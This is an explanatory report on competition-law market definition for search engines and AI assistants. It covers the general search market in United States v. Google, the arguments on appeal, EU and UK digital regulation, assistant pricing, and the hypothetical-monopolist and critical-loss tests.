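# How competition law defines markets when AI assistants substitute for search

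## What a relevant market is, and how search engines and AI assistants earn money

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what powerful firms may do to their rivals and customers. Many of its rules bind only a firm that holds a monopoly or a dominant position, so a court or regulator must first establish that position. It usually starts by asking what customers could use instead of the firm's product. The answer defines the relevant market, which is the set of products in a given area that constrain one another enough for a court to judge market power within that set.

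For most of the web's history, people found answers on it with general search engines, such as Google Search or Bing, which search the web to answer queries on any subject. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have taken many of the same questions to AI assistants, which are conversational services built on large language models. Most users pay nothing for either. Whether search engines and AI assistants belong in the same market is now in dispute, and the answer can decide a competition case.

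For example, suppose people send 100 million queries a day to search engines, and one company handles 90 million of them, giving it a 90% share. Suppose people also send 80 million queries a day to AI assistants run by other companies. If a court decides that the assistants compete with the search engines, the market grows to 180 million queries and the company's share drops to 50%, even though it has lost no users.

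In the US government's 1945 case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand considered how to define the market. Alcoa's share was roughly 90%, 64% or 33%, depending on whether he counted recycled metal and the ingot that Alcoa kept for its own factories. He thought 90% was enough for a monopoly, 64% was doubtful and 33% was plainly too low. The EU's Court of Justice held in *AKZO* (1991) that a 50% share is evidence of dominance, barring exceptional circumstances, whereas a US monopoly case based on that share would probably fail.

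### Substitution and market power

The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024) explains in detail how to draw a market's boundary. The Commission is the EU's executive body and competition authority. The notice defines market power as the ability to profitably keep prices above the competitive level for a period of time, or to keep quantity, quality, variety or innovation below that level. The second half of the definition matters most for free products, because a search engine that charges its users nothing can still exercise market power over them, for instance by crowding its results with advertisements.

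When defining a market, the Commission mainly considers demand-side substitution, which means switching by customers. It starts from the product of the firm under investigation and asks which readily available alternatives customers would switch to if the terms got worse, and to what extent. The evidence includes what the products do, what people use them for, how difficult or expensive it is to switch, and whether customers have switched before.

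Supply-side substitution happens when producers switch from making one product to making another. The Commission's standard example is stainless steel. A customer who needs one grade cannot use another, so on the demand side each grade might look like its own market. But the Commission put the grades together because a steel mill can switch between them quickly, on the same equipment and at little extra cost. It groups products this way only if most suppliers can switch in the short term without significant new investment or risk. Cheese may fail this test because a maker of one kind can face real costs and delays before selling another.

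A company with a good language model but no index of the web cannot quickly start offering a search engine with the equipment it has. The Commission calls the threat of such slower entry "potential competition" and does not count it as part of the market. When it reviewed the merger of Staples and Office Depot, for example, it considered whether Amazon might start supplying offices under contract, but it did not include Amazon's ordinary retail sales when it calculated market shares.

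After defining a market, the Commission still considers competitive pressure from rivals outside it, along with barriers to entry and other facts that market shares don't capture. It does not always settle the market's exact boundary. When the luxury group LVMH bought Tiffany, the Commission left open how finely to divide luxury goods because it found no competition concern however they were divided. The Commission also warns against using "market" as businesses do, since they can mean a whole industry. If an executive tells investors that Google and OpenAI are fighting for the same market, that is an opinion about rivalry. Showing whether users treat the two services as substitutes requires separate evidence.

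### Which laws require a market

A firm violates Section 2 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, if it acquires or keeps a monopoly by improperly excluding rivals. Being large is not in itself illegal. Plaintiffs ordinarily have to define a market and prove that the firm has monopoly power in it, as the government did in *United States v. Google*, which began in 2020. *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, reports that the original argument over the market left out generative AI.

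The nearest European equivalent is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which a firm may hold a dominant position but may not abuse it. The European Commission generally defines a market to assess dominance. It also regularly defines one in merger control, where authorities examine a proposed merger for its likely effect on competition and can block it. A merger case is mostly about a change in market power, while a dominance case is about power the firm already has. Some competition cases don't require a market definition, and the Commission usually omits it when rivals have formed a cartel.

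Two newer regimes rely on categories that legislators defined in advance. The EU's Digital Markets Act lists "core platform services", including online search engines and virtual assistants. The Commission presumes a company to be a "gatekeeper", with special duties, if it is large enough by turnover or stock-market value and one of its listed services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company cannot avoid this designation by arguing that the true market is wider.

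Under the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can give a firm "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity if the firm has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity. The authority therefore has to consider rivals and substitutes, but it does not have to define a formal market.

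The status of an AI assistant can therefore depend on which law applies. In an antitrust case, it depends mainly on how users behave. Under the Digital Markets Act, it depends more on whether an assistant that searches the web meets the definition of an "online search engine", and the Commission has already accepted that some do.

### How the products work

A search engine does much of its work before anyone types a query. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and copy what they find. The engine organises the copies into an index, which it can search far faster than the web itself. When a query arrives, the engine works out what the user probably means, pulls candidate pages from the index and ranks them. Records of what earlier users typed and clicked help with all of this. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers on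 a July 2026 decision under the Digital Markets Act, puts Google's share of search in Europe at more than 90%. The Commission considers that position partly self-reinforcing, because Google has more user data than anyone else and keeps its users by using that data to improve its results.

An AI assistant is built on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model can draft a letter, correct computer code or explain photosynthesis without consulting the web. But its training data stop at some date, so on its own it cannot report this morning's news or the current price of a flight. To answer such questions, the assistant uses grounding, which means it retrieves web pages at the time of the request and bases its answer on them. This requires a search index, either the developer's own or one that another company supplies.

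Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, use the term "AI search" for this combination of retrieval and a written answer. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT for paying subscribers on 31 October 2024, for free users with an account that December, and for people without an account on 5 February 2025. Shi and colleagues point out that even now only some ChatGPT sessions retrieve anything from the web. This makes it harder to define a market, because people use the same product sometimes in place of a search engine and sometimes in place of a tutor or copy-editor. The number of conversations is therefore a poor measure of how many searches ChatGPT has replaced.

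Google has built assistants into search. AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes for the results page. AI Mode lets users ask follow-up questions inside Google Search and get composed answers with links. Google also offers Gemini, a separate assistant with its own app. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported in October that the app had more than a billion monthly users. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, concludes from the company's remarks to investors that AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional Search are becoming one product. If she is right, a market that includes search engines but excludes assistants would have to either divide a single Google page or count everything on it as search while excluding a very similar answer from ChatGPT.

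### Who pays

Users pay no money for Google Search. Its revenue comes from advertisers, who bid for places beside the results for particular queries and typically pay when somebody clicks. This makes it a two-sided platform, meaning a business that serves two groups at once, where the demand of one group depends on the other. Advertisers come because the users are there. If the search engine shows so many advertisements that users leave, its advertising space loses value, which limits how many it can profitably show.

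For a platform that serves two groups, the European Commission may define one market covering both or a separate market for each. In the LinkedIn case, it found a single market for online recruitment that included job seekers and recruiters. In the Mastercard case, it separated issuing cards to shoppers from handling payments for shops. Separate markets make more sense when the two groups have different alternatives, as users and advertisers seem to have in search. For a health query, ChatGPT can be a substitute for Google for the user but not for the advertiser. Someone with a rash can describe it to ChatGPT instead of typing it into Google, but a company selling skin cream cannot advertise to them there, because OpenAI does not place ads around health topics, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users*.

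The Commission also accepts that a free product can have a relevant market, since a platform may charge one group nothing in order to attract it and sell to the other. Because customers have no price to react to, the Commission gives more weight to what the product does, what people use it for and how easily they can switch to something else.

Assistants have more sources of income than search engines do. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, and usage-based fees from software developers. Advertising is the newest. OpenAI began testing it in the United States on 9 February 2026, on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, advertising was available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it.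 More than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

ChatGPT still earns little from advertising relative to the size of its audience. At the end of August, its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, or about $1 for each weekly user, compared with $240 a year from a subscriber to Plus, the ordinary paid plan. But the move toward advertising is fairly clear, and Google is making it too. Google has tested advertisements in AI Mode, and *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported in December that the company was hiring an engineering director to develop advertisements for the Gemini app, using clues from several messages in a conversation to infer what a person might buy.

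Paid plans run from a few dollars a month to several hundred. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) gave US prices of $8 for Go and $20 for Plus in January, and CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing* listed the same prices in October. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists the three more expensive Pro plans. For Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, *What is the Max plan?* from Anthropic gives the price of Max, and AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing* gives the prices of the other plans.

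| US price per month, late 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No charge | Free, with advertising | Free |
| Low-cost plan | Go, $8, with advertising | None |
| Ordinary plan | Plus, $20 | Pro, $20 |
| Heavy use | Pro, $100, $200 or $500 | Max, $100; Ultra, $200 |
| Business, per user | Business, from $25 | Team, from $25 |

Developers who build Claude into their own software pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. In October 2026, NoCode MBA listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens sent to the model and $10 per million tokens it generates. These customers are buying a software component, and most of them could not replace it with a search engine's results page.

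Some use of AI assistants brings in no money from users or advertisers. The free Gemini app does not yet show its planned advertisements, so Google bears the cost of answering questions there. Go subscribers, by contrast, pay $8 a month and also see advertisements.

Users of the free version of ChatGPT also face a trade-off between advertising and the amount of service they get, though they pay no money. The Decoder reported when the advertising test began that free users could refuse advertisements, but would then get fewer messages a day.

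## Choosing the starting product: the general search market in United States v. Google

The US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 over its contracts with Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and mobile carriers. Google paid these companies to make its search engine the default, meaning the one a browser's search bar uses unless the user chooses another. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta put these payments at more than $26 billion in 2021. In return, Google's partners agreed not to preload any other general search engine. The government argued that this deprived rivals such as Microsoft's Bing of the users they needed to improve.

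Because the plaintiffs challenged these contracts, they had little choice but to use general search as the starting product. A default must handle any query a user types, and only a general search engine can do that. No major browser lets users set Amazon or TikTok as the default.

The starting product depends on the complaint. A second group of 38 states also accused Google of excluding specialised search providers, which answer queries in one field, such as Amazon for shopping and Expedia for travel. Mehta ruled for Google on that theory before the trial. If it had been the whole case, an investigator would probably have started from hotel search or product search, and the list of rivals would have been very different.

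### The markets on offer

On 5 August 2024, after a nine-week trial the previous autumn, Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search services (the search engines themselves) and general search text advertising (the paid links that look like ordinary results and are labeled "Sponsored"). Google prevailed on the other two markets the plaintiffs proposed, but Mehta rejected the two that Google proposed.

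| Proposed market | Proposed by | Google's share, 2020 | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General search services | All plaintiffs | 89.2% of queries | A market; Google has monopoly power |
| General search text advertising | All plaintiffs | 88% | A market; Google has monopoly power |
| Search advertising, on any site that answers queries | Justice Department's group | 74% | A market; no monopoly power |
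| General search advertising, of every type | Second group of states | – | Not a market |
| Query responses, from any online source | Google | – | Not a market |
| All digital advertising | Google | – | Not a market |

Google did not contest its share of queries, which rose to 94.9% on mobile devices. Bing came second with 5.5% overall.

Mehta found that Google had monopoly power in the text advertising market but not in the broader search advertising market. The text advertising market leaves out everything on Amazon and the shopping advertisements that retailers buy to show a product's picture and price. Google held 88% of that market, and prices had risen since 2016. The search advertising market includes both. Google's share of it was 74% and falling, Amazon had about 19%, and the price of Google's shopping advertisements had barely changed. Mehta thought that even 74% was too high, because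 the plaintiffs had left out some of Amazon's advertisements. He also cited Amazon, Walmart and Target as evidence that newcomers could enter and grow.

Mehta treated text advertisements separately for several reasons. A bank cannot buy a shopping advertisement because it has no physical product to picture, and 92.5% of Google's advertisers bought only text advertisements. Google had also found in tests that it could raise text advertisement prices by 5% or more without losing many customers.

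### Drawing the line with the Brown Shoe indicia

US courts put products in the same market if consumers find them reasonably interchangeable for the same purposes. Economists can check this with the hypothetical-monopolist test, by assessing whether a single seller of a group of products could profitably worsen its terms. None of the plaintiffs' economists ran a quantitative version of the test. Mehta found that understandable because users pay nothing for general search. He relied instead on the "practical indicia" that the Supreme Court listed in *Brown Shoe v. United States*, a 1962 case about a merger of shoe companies.

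Under these seven indicia, courts consider whether the industry or the public recognises the market, and whether the product has unusual features and uses, specialised production facilities, distinct customers, distinct prices, specialist sellers, and buyers who react to price changes. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, treats the indicia as stand-ins for direct proof that customers would switch. Mehta set aside the ones about price and defined the general search market mainly by three of the others.

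Judge Mehta began with the product's characteristics and uses. A search engine takes queries on any subject. About 80% of Google's queries are noncommercial, meaning Google does not try to sell an advertisement against them. Nearly 12% are navigational, as when somebody types "home depot" to reach the company's website. Jonathan Baker, an economist for the states, gave the example of a search for "UFOs", which returned nearly two billion results on Google, about 10,000 on Amazon (all of them things to buy), and none on Expedia.

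The plaintiffs called a search engine a "one-stop shop", like a supermarket. Google's economist, Mark Israel, replied that people don't use it that way, since the median visit to Google lasts 20 seconds and consists of one query. Mehta agreed that the comparison was poor but thought the flaw didn't matter, because people return to the same search engine for one unrelated thing after another, with almost no effort, and no specialised provider can meet that range of needs.

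The best evidence of industry recognition came from Google's own contracts. Some of them stopped phone makers and carriers from preloading Bing, Yahoo or DuckDuckGo but let them preload Amazon or Instagram. Google was paying to keep out the companies it thought could take its place. The other evidence is weaker. Google usually compared the quality of its results with Bing's, but, as its employees testified, comparing two search engines is much easier than comparing one with TikTok. Starting in 2009, Google tracked its "market share" against other search engines only, but it later stopped, for reasons that are not in the trial record.

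The production test looks at how easily other companies could start making the product. Mehta adapted it to a free service by asking whether Amazon or Meta could quickly offer something similar if the quality of Google's search fell sharply. He thought they obviously could not. Google had estimated that Apple would need about $20 billion of capital spending to reproduce the infrastructure behind Google's search engine.

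These indicia are convincing evidence that a search engine is a different kind of product from a shopping site. They are weaker evidence of where users would go if Google got worse, which is what a market definition is supposed to capture.

### Why Amazon and TikTok stayed out

Google proposed a market for "query responses". Its economist, Mark Israel, argued that people choose where to look each time they want something online, and that Google competes for each query with any other service that can answer it. For a query about blenders, that competitor might be Amazon. In a 2020 Bank of America survey, 58% of users said they went to Amazon first when they wanted to buy something online, compared with 25% who went first to Google.

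Mehta accepted that Google and Amazon compete for shopping queries, and that Google built its shopping, flight and hotel features partly in response to such rivals. But he held that products must be interchangeable for the same purposes, and that being interchangeable for only one purpose is not enough. He relied on earlier cases in which courts had recognised a market for office-supply superstores even though people also bought pens elsewhere, and had treated organic supermarkets as separate from ordinary ones even though many people shopped at both.

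He also found that search engines and specialised providers are complements, meaning that people use them together. According to Baker, specialised providers got between 33% and 88% of their online traffic through search engines, depending on the field. Google's researchers had found in 2019 that members of loyalty schemes such as Amazon Prime were more likely to search on Google. In 2020 they found that people who started using any of six apps, including Amazon, eBay and Walmart, then used Google more on their phones.

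The US District Court for the District of Columbia gave these studies considerable weight, perhaps more than they justify. Someone furnishing a flat will search more on both Google and Amazon in the same month, so use of the two will rise together even for a person who would readily do all of that searching on Amazon if Google got worse. Baker's traffic figures also leave out mobile apps, where people are most likely to bypass Google. The studies undercut the idea that Amazon was taking queries from Google, but they cannot show how many users Google would lose if it lowered its quality.

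The case for including social media in the market was weaker. Google produced a study in which 63% of daily TikTok users aged 18 to 24 said they had used TikTok as a search engine in the past week. But the study did not report what they had searched for or how good the results were, and a TikTok search returns only content on TikTok.

### Why AI assistants barely featured

Timing largely explains why the case focused on Amazon, Yelp and Facebook rather than AI assistants. The two sides had been arguing about those companies for three years by the trial in autumn 2023. The market shares came from 2020, and the parties finished gathering evidence in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release.

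In the ruling, Mehta discussed AI mainly as something that search engines use. He noted that Google launched its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, one day before Microsoft announced a chatbot for Bing, and called this perhaps the clearest example of competition improving search. Google also argued that AI was making it easier to enter the market. Mehta replied that AI could not yet replace crawling, indexing and ranking, and gave the example of Neeva, a start-up that built an AI-enhanced search engine and closed within four years. He thought AI might one day transform search, "but not anytime soon".

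Mehta considered whether AI would help somebody build another search engine, but he did not decide whether people would take their questions to ChatGPT instead. If he had to, his reasons for excluding Amazon would be hard to reuse. Unlike Amazon, ChatGPT can answer a query such as "UFOs", and assistants can answer the kind of noncommercial questions that make up four-fifths of Google's queries. Navigational queries are a better reason to separate assistants from search engines, since a person who types "home depot" usually wants the website, not a paragraph about it.

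### Google's argument on appeal

In its *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026), filed on 22 May, Google asks the D.C. Circuit to overturn the whole judgment, arguing among other things that Mehta defined the market incorrectly.

Google says it earns nothing on the roughly 80% of queries that are noncommercial, and answers them free to attract people who will later make commercial ones. For the other 20%, it says it competes with companies such as Amazon and Expedia, which sell advertisements against the same queries and often sell the product too. Google concludes that these companies belong in the same market as it does. The plaintiffs never claimed that Google had a monopoly in a market that wide, so a ruling for Google on this point could end the search claim without anyone calculating Google's share of the wider market.

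Google relies on two Supreme Court decisions. One is *United States v. Continental Can* (1964), in which the Court treated glass and metal containers as one market for the uses in which they competed, although they came from separate industries and neither suited every use. Google compares this with Mehta's remark that search engines and specialised providers have different business models, and says that companies often compete by having different business models.

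In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), a credit card case, the Court held that the market could not include only merchants, because a card company cannot sell a transaction unless a shopper and a merchant agree to it at the same moment. Google admits that search has a different structure. But it argues that the case also has a broader lesson, that courts must consider how a company makes its money, and that Mehta ignored this when he set aside pricing because search is free.

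Google also complains that the plaintiffs offered no figures on how often users switch between search engines and specialised providers, and wrongly claims that Mehta found this "surprising". On the page Google cites, he was surprised that nobody had run a hypothetical-monopolist test on the *advertising* markets, where there are prices to test. He had just called the lack of such a test understandable for general search.

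The complaint has some merit. Apart from an internal Google experiment with lower-quality results, the plaintiffs had little quantitative evidence of how users respond when search gets worse. But Google's claim that users switch from its search engine to specialised providers more often than to Bing is also poorly supported, because it rests mainly on counts of the queries each service receives. People can search on both Google and Amazon without paying for either, so a large number of queries on each does not show that anybody has switched.

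### The government's reply

In the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, the government first argues that Google cannot now claim that only commercial queries count, because appeals courts generally refuse to hear arguments that a party did not make at trial. At trial, Google asked for a market based on how consumers use search engines and included Wikipedia, which carries no commercial queries. The government's objection seems mostly right, though Google's expert Mark Israel did testify at trial that shopping and local sites were among Google's main competitors.

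The change of argument matters because adding Amazon to the market does little to Google's share unless the court also disregards the queries that earn nothing. Israel compared weekly traffic for 25 of the most popular shopping queries and counted 5.1 million on Google, 3.7 million on Amazon and 0.4 million on Bing. Google's share of these queries is 93% without Amazon and 55% with it. But only a fifth of Google's queries are commercial. For a rough estimate of the effect on a market for all queries, suppose that the same is true of the other search engines, and that specialised providers are as strong in every commercial field as Amazon is in this sample. Adding those providers would then lower Google's share from 89% to about 79%. To bring it down to 50%, they would have to handle nearly four times as many commercial queries as all the search engines combined.

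The government gives several reasons not to disregard them. It reads *American Express* as a decision about platforms that complete a transaction between two parties at once, and points out that Google conceded before the trial court that its search engine is not such a platform. It also disputes the claim about money, because Google sells advertisements on some navigational queries, which specialised providers cannot answer, and earns fees by supplying results to other search engines. Google's chief economist had explained that the company answers questions about ancient history so that people will come to it when they want to buy a frying pan.

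The frying pan example can support both sides. Google can argue that it confirms companies are really competing for the sale. But if people choose where to shop partly based on where they get answers about history, those answers are part of what they are choosing, and Amazon doesn't offer them. That supports Mehta's view of a search engine as a bundle. A simpler objection to Google's approach is that a person looking up ancient history uses the product and is worse off if the results deteriorate, whether or not Google makes money from the query.

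*Continental Can* helps Google less than Google suggests. The US Department of Justice cites it to show that markets can overlap, because the Court recognised separate markets for metal and glass containers as well as a combined one. A wider market that includes Amazon could therefore exist alongside the narrower one. The government says the choice between the two markets depends on the conduct at issue. Google had locked up defaults that only search engines could fill, so the useful question was whether it could harm competition among search engines.

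Google's strongest argument may come from the judge's later ruling. In his September 2025 remedies decision, Judge Mehta found that AI chatbots put competitive pressure on search engines even though they have many uses that search engines lack. Google calls this finding a complete rebuttal of the market he had defined. If a chatbot can compete with a search engine despite being a different sort of product, it is hard to see why being different should exclude Amazon from the market.

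The answer is probably that a product can worry a monopolist for years before it becomes a substitute, as in *United States v. Microsoft*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2001. Microsoft had a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers and feared "middleware", such as the Netscape browser, which might one day have let programs run on any operating system. The court accepted that middleware was a threat but left it out of the market because consumers could not yet use it in place of Windows. The government uses the case against Google's point about specialised providers, and it applies equally well to chatbots.

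Mehta's two findings are therefore consistent, at least legally. They also concern different periods, since the trial ended in 2023 and he described the chatbots in 2025. Google has to make this argument carefully, because later in the same brief it objects to sharing data with AI companies, arguing that their products are outside the search market.

The outcome may depend on whether the judges treat market definition as a question of law or of fact. An appeals court decides questions of law afresh but overturns a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error. Google presents its objection as one of law and has not challenged any of the findings about the market as clearly erroneous. The government says market definition is mostly a matter of fact. If the court agrees, Google will find it hard to win, because it would have to do so despite the findings that search engines and specialised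 providers are complements.

Even if Google wins on general search, it might still be liable over text advertising. Google argues that the text advertising market depends on the search market, so a court that rejects the search market must reject both. The government replies that specialised providers don't sell text advertisements, and that Google has raised its prices for these advertisements without considering what rivals charge. It wants the court to uphold the verdict on text advertising alone if necessary.

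### Where the appeal stands

Google filed notice of appeal on 16 January 2026. The Justice Department and a group of states, which want stronger remedies, filed their own on 3 February (Bloomberg Law, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). The parties asked for the hearing to be held as early as 9 December, but the court had not scheduled one when the government filed its brief in October. The D.C. Circuit takes about a year from notice to decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026).

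Dozens of people and organizations that are not parties to the case have filed amicus briefs to offer the court their views. They include Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI and Gregory Werden, a former Justice Department economist who has written extensively on market definition. Several groups of economists and lawyers focus mainly on issues other than market definition. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026) supports Google and discusses how to tell unlawful exclusion from ordinary competition and how to measure the effect of exclusive contracts when rival products differ. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) asks the court to uphold the verdict and ban the payments for default placement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*, from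 eight economists, lawyers and technologists, also argues for stronger remedies.

### What to write down first

Before looking at anyone's market share, an analyst should write down four things: the conduct, the product, the user group and the date.

The analyst identifies the challenged conduct first because it narrows the choice of starting product. Suppose Google paid phone makers to preload Gemini and keep other assistants off the home screen. The analyst would start from AI assistants and include search engines in the market only if enough users would turn to them instead. For a complaint about default search engines, the analyst would start from search engines and consider ChatGPT as a possible substitute. The answer for the same pair of products could differ depending on which one the analyst starts from.

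The note on the product should specify whether it is a whole service or one type of query, since Google and Judge Mehta disagree mainly about this. It should also specify the user group, because Google's argument about the 80% shifts from people who search to advertisers, and the two groups have different alternatives.

Google's 89.2% share dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. The appeals court is unlikely to rule before 2027 on the market in which that share was measured.

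## Running the hypothetical-monopolist test on a free service

Judge Mehta excused the plaintiffs for not running a quantitative hypothetical-monopolist test on general search, because people pay nothing to use it. The test is still economists' standard way to decide whether two products belong in the same market, and a case about AI assistants will probably involve some version of it. The test is mostly arithmetic when a product has a price, but applying it to a free search engine or assistant requires deciding what would make the service slightly worse, and economists have no accepted way to do that.

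### The steps

1. Choose a candidate group of products, starting with the one under investigation.
2. Imagine that a single profit-seeking company is the only present and future seller of everything in the group. It makes the terms of at least one product slightly but lastingly worse, while the terms of everything outside the group stay the same.
3. Estimate how much use the group loses.
4. Compare the profit lost on the customers who leave with the extra profit on those who stay.
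5. If the company comes out ahead, the group is a market. If it doesn't, add the closest substitute and start again.

Suppose the candidate group is Google Search alone, and so many users would leave for Bing that the change would be unprofitable. The economist then adds Bing and the other search engines. The hypothetical monopolist now owns the services most of those users would switch to, so it loses fewer of them. If too many would still leave for ChatGPT, the economist adds AI assistants and runs the test a third time.

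The test shows only whether a group of products is too narrow to be a market. If one group passes, a wider group usually will too, so a case can have several valid markets, one inside another. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, a section of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, illustrates this with a merger that monopolised all the world's food, which would harm competition in food, baked goods, cookies, low-fat cookies, and premium low-fat chocolate chip cookies. Likewise, a finding that search engines pass the test would not rule out a wider market that also includes assistants.

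### What the official guidance requires

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote the 2023 guidelines for reviewing mergers, but courts have adapted the test for monopoly cases. Earlier versions described the worsened terms as a small but significant, non-transitory increase in price (SSNIP). The 2023 version adds "or other worsening of terms", which can mean lower quality, poorer service or less effort to innovate. *An Overview of Market Definition in the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2023), from the consulting firm Secretariat, suggests that economists and lawyers already understood the test this way.

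When the test is applied to price, the US agencies often use a 5% increase. The European Commission normally uses 5 to 10%, according to its 2024 notice on market definition.

The hypothetical-monopolist test is optional for both the US agencies and the European Commission. The US agencies list it as one of four ways to identify a market, along with the *Brown Shoe* indicia, direct evidence of market power, and direct evidence that the merging companies compete. The Commission says that in most cases the test is only a framework for interpreting other evidence, and the EU's General Court has accepted market definitions reached without it.

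Some specialists think the US agencies went too far in demoting the test. Carl Shapiro (2024), in *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*, argues that this may weaken enforcement against mergers between competitors. Jonathan Jacobson, who traced market definition through every version of the guidelines since 1968, thinks the test gave the agencies valuable consistency from 1982 until the 2023 version.

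The US guidelines and the EU notice were still current in December 2026. In *Merger Guidelines* (2025), a memo to his staff, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson kept the US guidelines after the change of administration. He said in the FTC's announcement that rewriting guidelines is slow and expensive, and that agencies should do it sparingly. WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reports that he and his counterpart at the Justice Department both considered the text imperfect and left room to revise it later. The Justice Department cited the guidelines against Google in October 2026.

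The European Commission is rewriting its merger guidelines, which are separate from the notice. It planned to finish them by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*.

### Critical loss when there is a price

Search advertising has a price, so it shows how the test normally works. In an invented example, one company owns every search engine and sells advertisers a million clicks a day at $1 each. Its margin is 60%, meaning it keeps 60 cents per click after the cost of supplying each extra click. Its daily profit is $600,000.

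The company raises the price by 5%, to $1.05, and its margin rises to 65 cents a click. To earn $600,000 again, it has to sell about 923,000 clicks. Its critical loss, the most it can lose before the increase reduces its profit, is therefore about 77,000 clicks, or 7.7%.

For the general formula, let t be the price rise and m the margin, both as a share of the old price, and let L be the share of sales lost. The company earned m on each unit before. It now earns m + t, but on only 1 − L as many units. It breaks even when

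(m + t)(1 − L) = m, which gives L = t / (t + m).

With a 5% price rise and a 60% margin, the critical loss L is 0.05 / 0.65, or 7.7%. The economist compares this with the predicted loss. If advertisers would buy 4% fewer clicks, profit rises from $600,000 to $624,000 and search advertising is a market. If they would buy 10% fewer, profit falls to $585,000 and the economist has to widen the group of products.

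The critical loss falls as the margin rises, from 14.3% at a margin of 30% to 5.3% at 90%. A company with high margins can therefore argue that losing very few customers would defeat a price rise, so its market must be wide. But high margins are also evidence about how customers respond to price. A company that keeps 60 cents of every dollar has a strong reason to cut its price if that would win many more sales. If it doesn't, its customers are probably not very sensitive to price.

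For this reason, the U.S. Department of Justice requires any estimate of the predicted loss to be consistent with the margins used to calculate the critical loss. The European Commission makes the same point in its notice.

### Comparing diversion with critical loss

Economists can also use the margin to estimate the predicted loss. If each search engine sets its own price to maximize profit, a slight price increase would gain it about as much money on the clicks it kept as it would lose on the clicks that went elsewhere. The predicted loss is therefore about t/m, the price increase divided by the margin, which is 8.3% of clicks in the example.

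Some of those lost clicks would go to other search engines. The aggregate diversion ratio is the share of a product's lost sales that goes to all the other products in the candidate group combined. US guidelines usually call it the recapture rate. Call it D. When every search engine raises its price together, advertisers gain nothing by moving between them, so the group as a whole loses only (1 − D) × t/m. The price rise is profitable if this is less than the critical loss:

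(1 − D) × t/m < t / (t + m), which simplifies to D > t / (t + m).

The aggregate diversion ratio must therefore exceed the critical loss. In the example, search engines are a market if more than 7.7% of the clicks one of them loses would go to the others. If the ratio were 20%, the group would lose 6.7% of its clicks and the price rise would be profitable.

This threshold is low enough that search engines could still be a market of their own even if more than nine-tenths of the lost clicks went to Amazon, Facebook and television. A product does not belong in the market just because many customers switch to it.

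The shortcut assumes that the products have similar sales, prices and margins, and that each company sets its prices independently. It also assumes that the cost of an extra unit stays the same and that demand falls in a roughly straight line as the price rises. If the monopolist raises the price of only one product, the threshold becomes t/m, or 8.3%.

The formula also gives the monopolist's break-even point, whereas the US test is based on what a profit-maximising company would do. If the most profitable increase must be at least 5%, the threshold in this example rises to 14.3%.

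The assumption of equal margins is doubtful for search. In its appeal brief, Google cites Apple's opinion that Bing was "horrible at monetizing advertising". A user who moves from Google to Bing would therefore bring the monopolist less money, and more users would have to make that switch for search engines to pass the test.

Google's ownership of Gemini creates another difficulty. In the ordinary test, the monopolist owns only the products in the candidate group, so a user who leaves Google Search for Gemini counts as lost. For companies with important products outside the group, the U.S. Department of Justice has a variant in which the companies in the group form a cartel and keep all their other products. Its example is a manufacturer that sells equipment and earns much of its income from spare parts. Here, a user who moves to Gemini still has some value to the cartel, so lowering search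 quality is less risky. But the free Gemini app shows no advertisements yet, so that value is mostly a guess about future revenue.

### What changes when the price is zero

A SSNIP on a free service leaves the price unchanged, because any percentage of zero is zero.

An economist could instead imagine a small fee, such as one cent a search. But charging for a free service also adds inconvenience, because people would have to open an account, enter a payment card and think about whether each query was worth a cent. Many would leave for that reason, including some who would have accepted a drop in quality worth one cent a search.

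A fee would also drive away some of the users whom advertisers pay to reach. The European Commission notes that such feedback makes the price test harder to apply to a platform that serves two groups. The test is much easier to apply to deodorant. When Unilever bought Sara Lee's brands, the Commission tested whether men's deodorants were in the same market as others by using supermarket scanner data, which recorded what people bought as prices changed. No such data exists for a service that has always been free.

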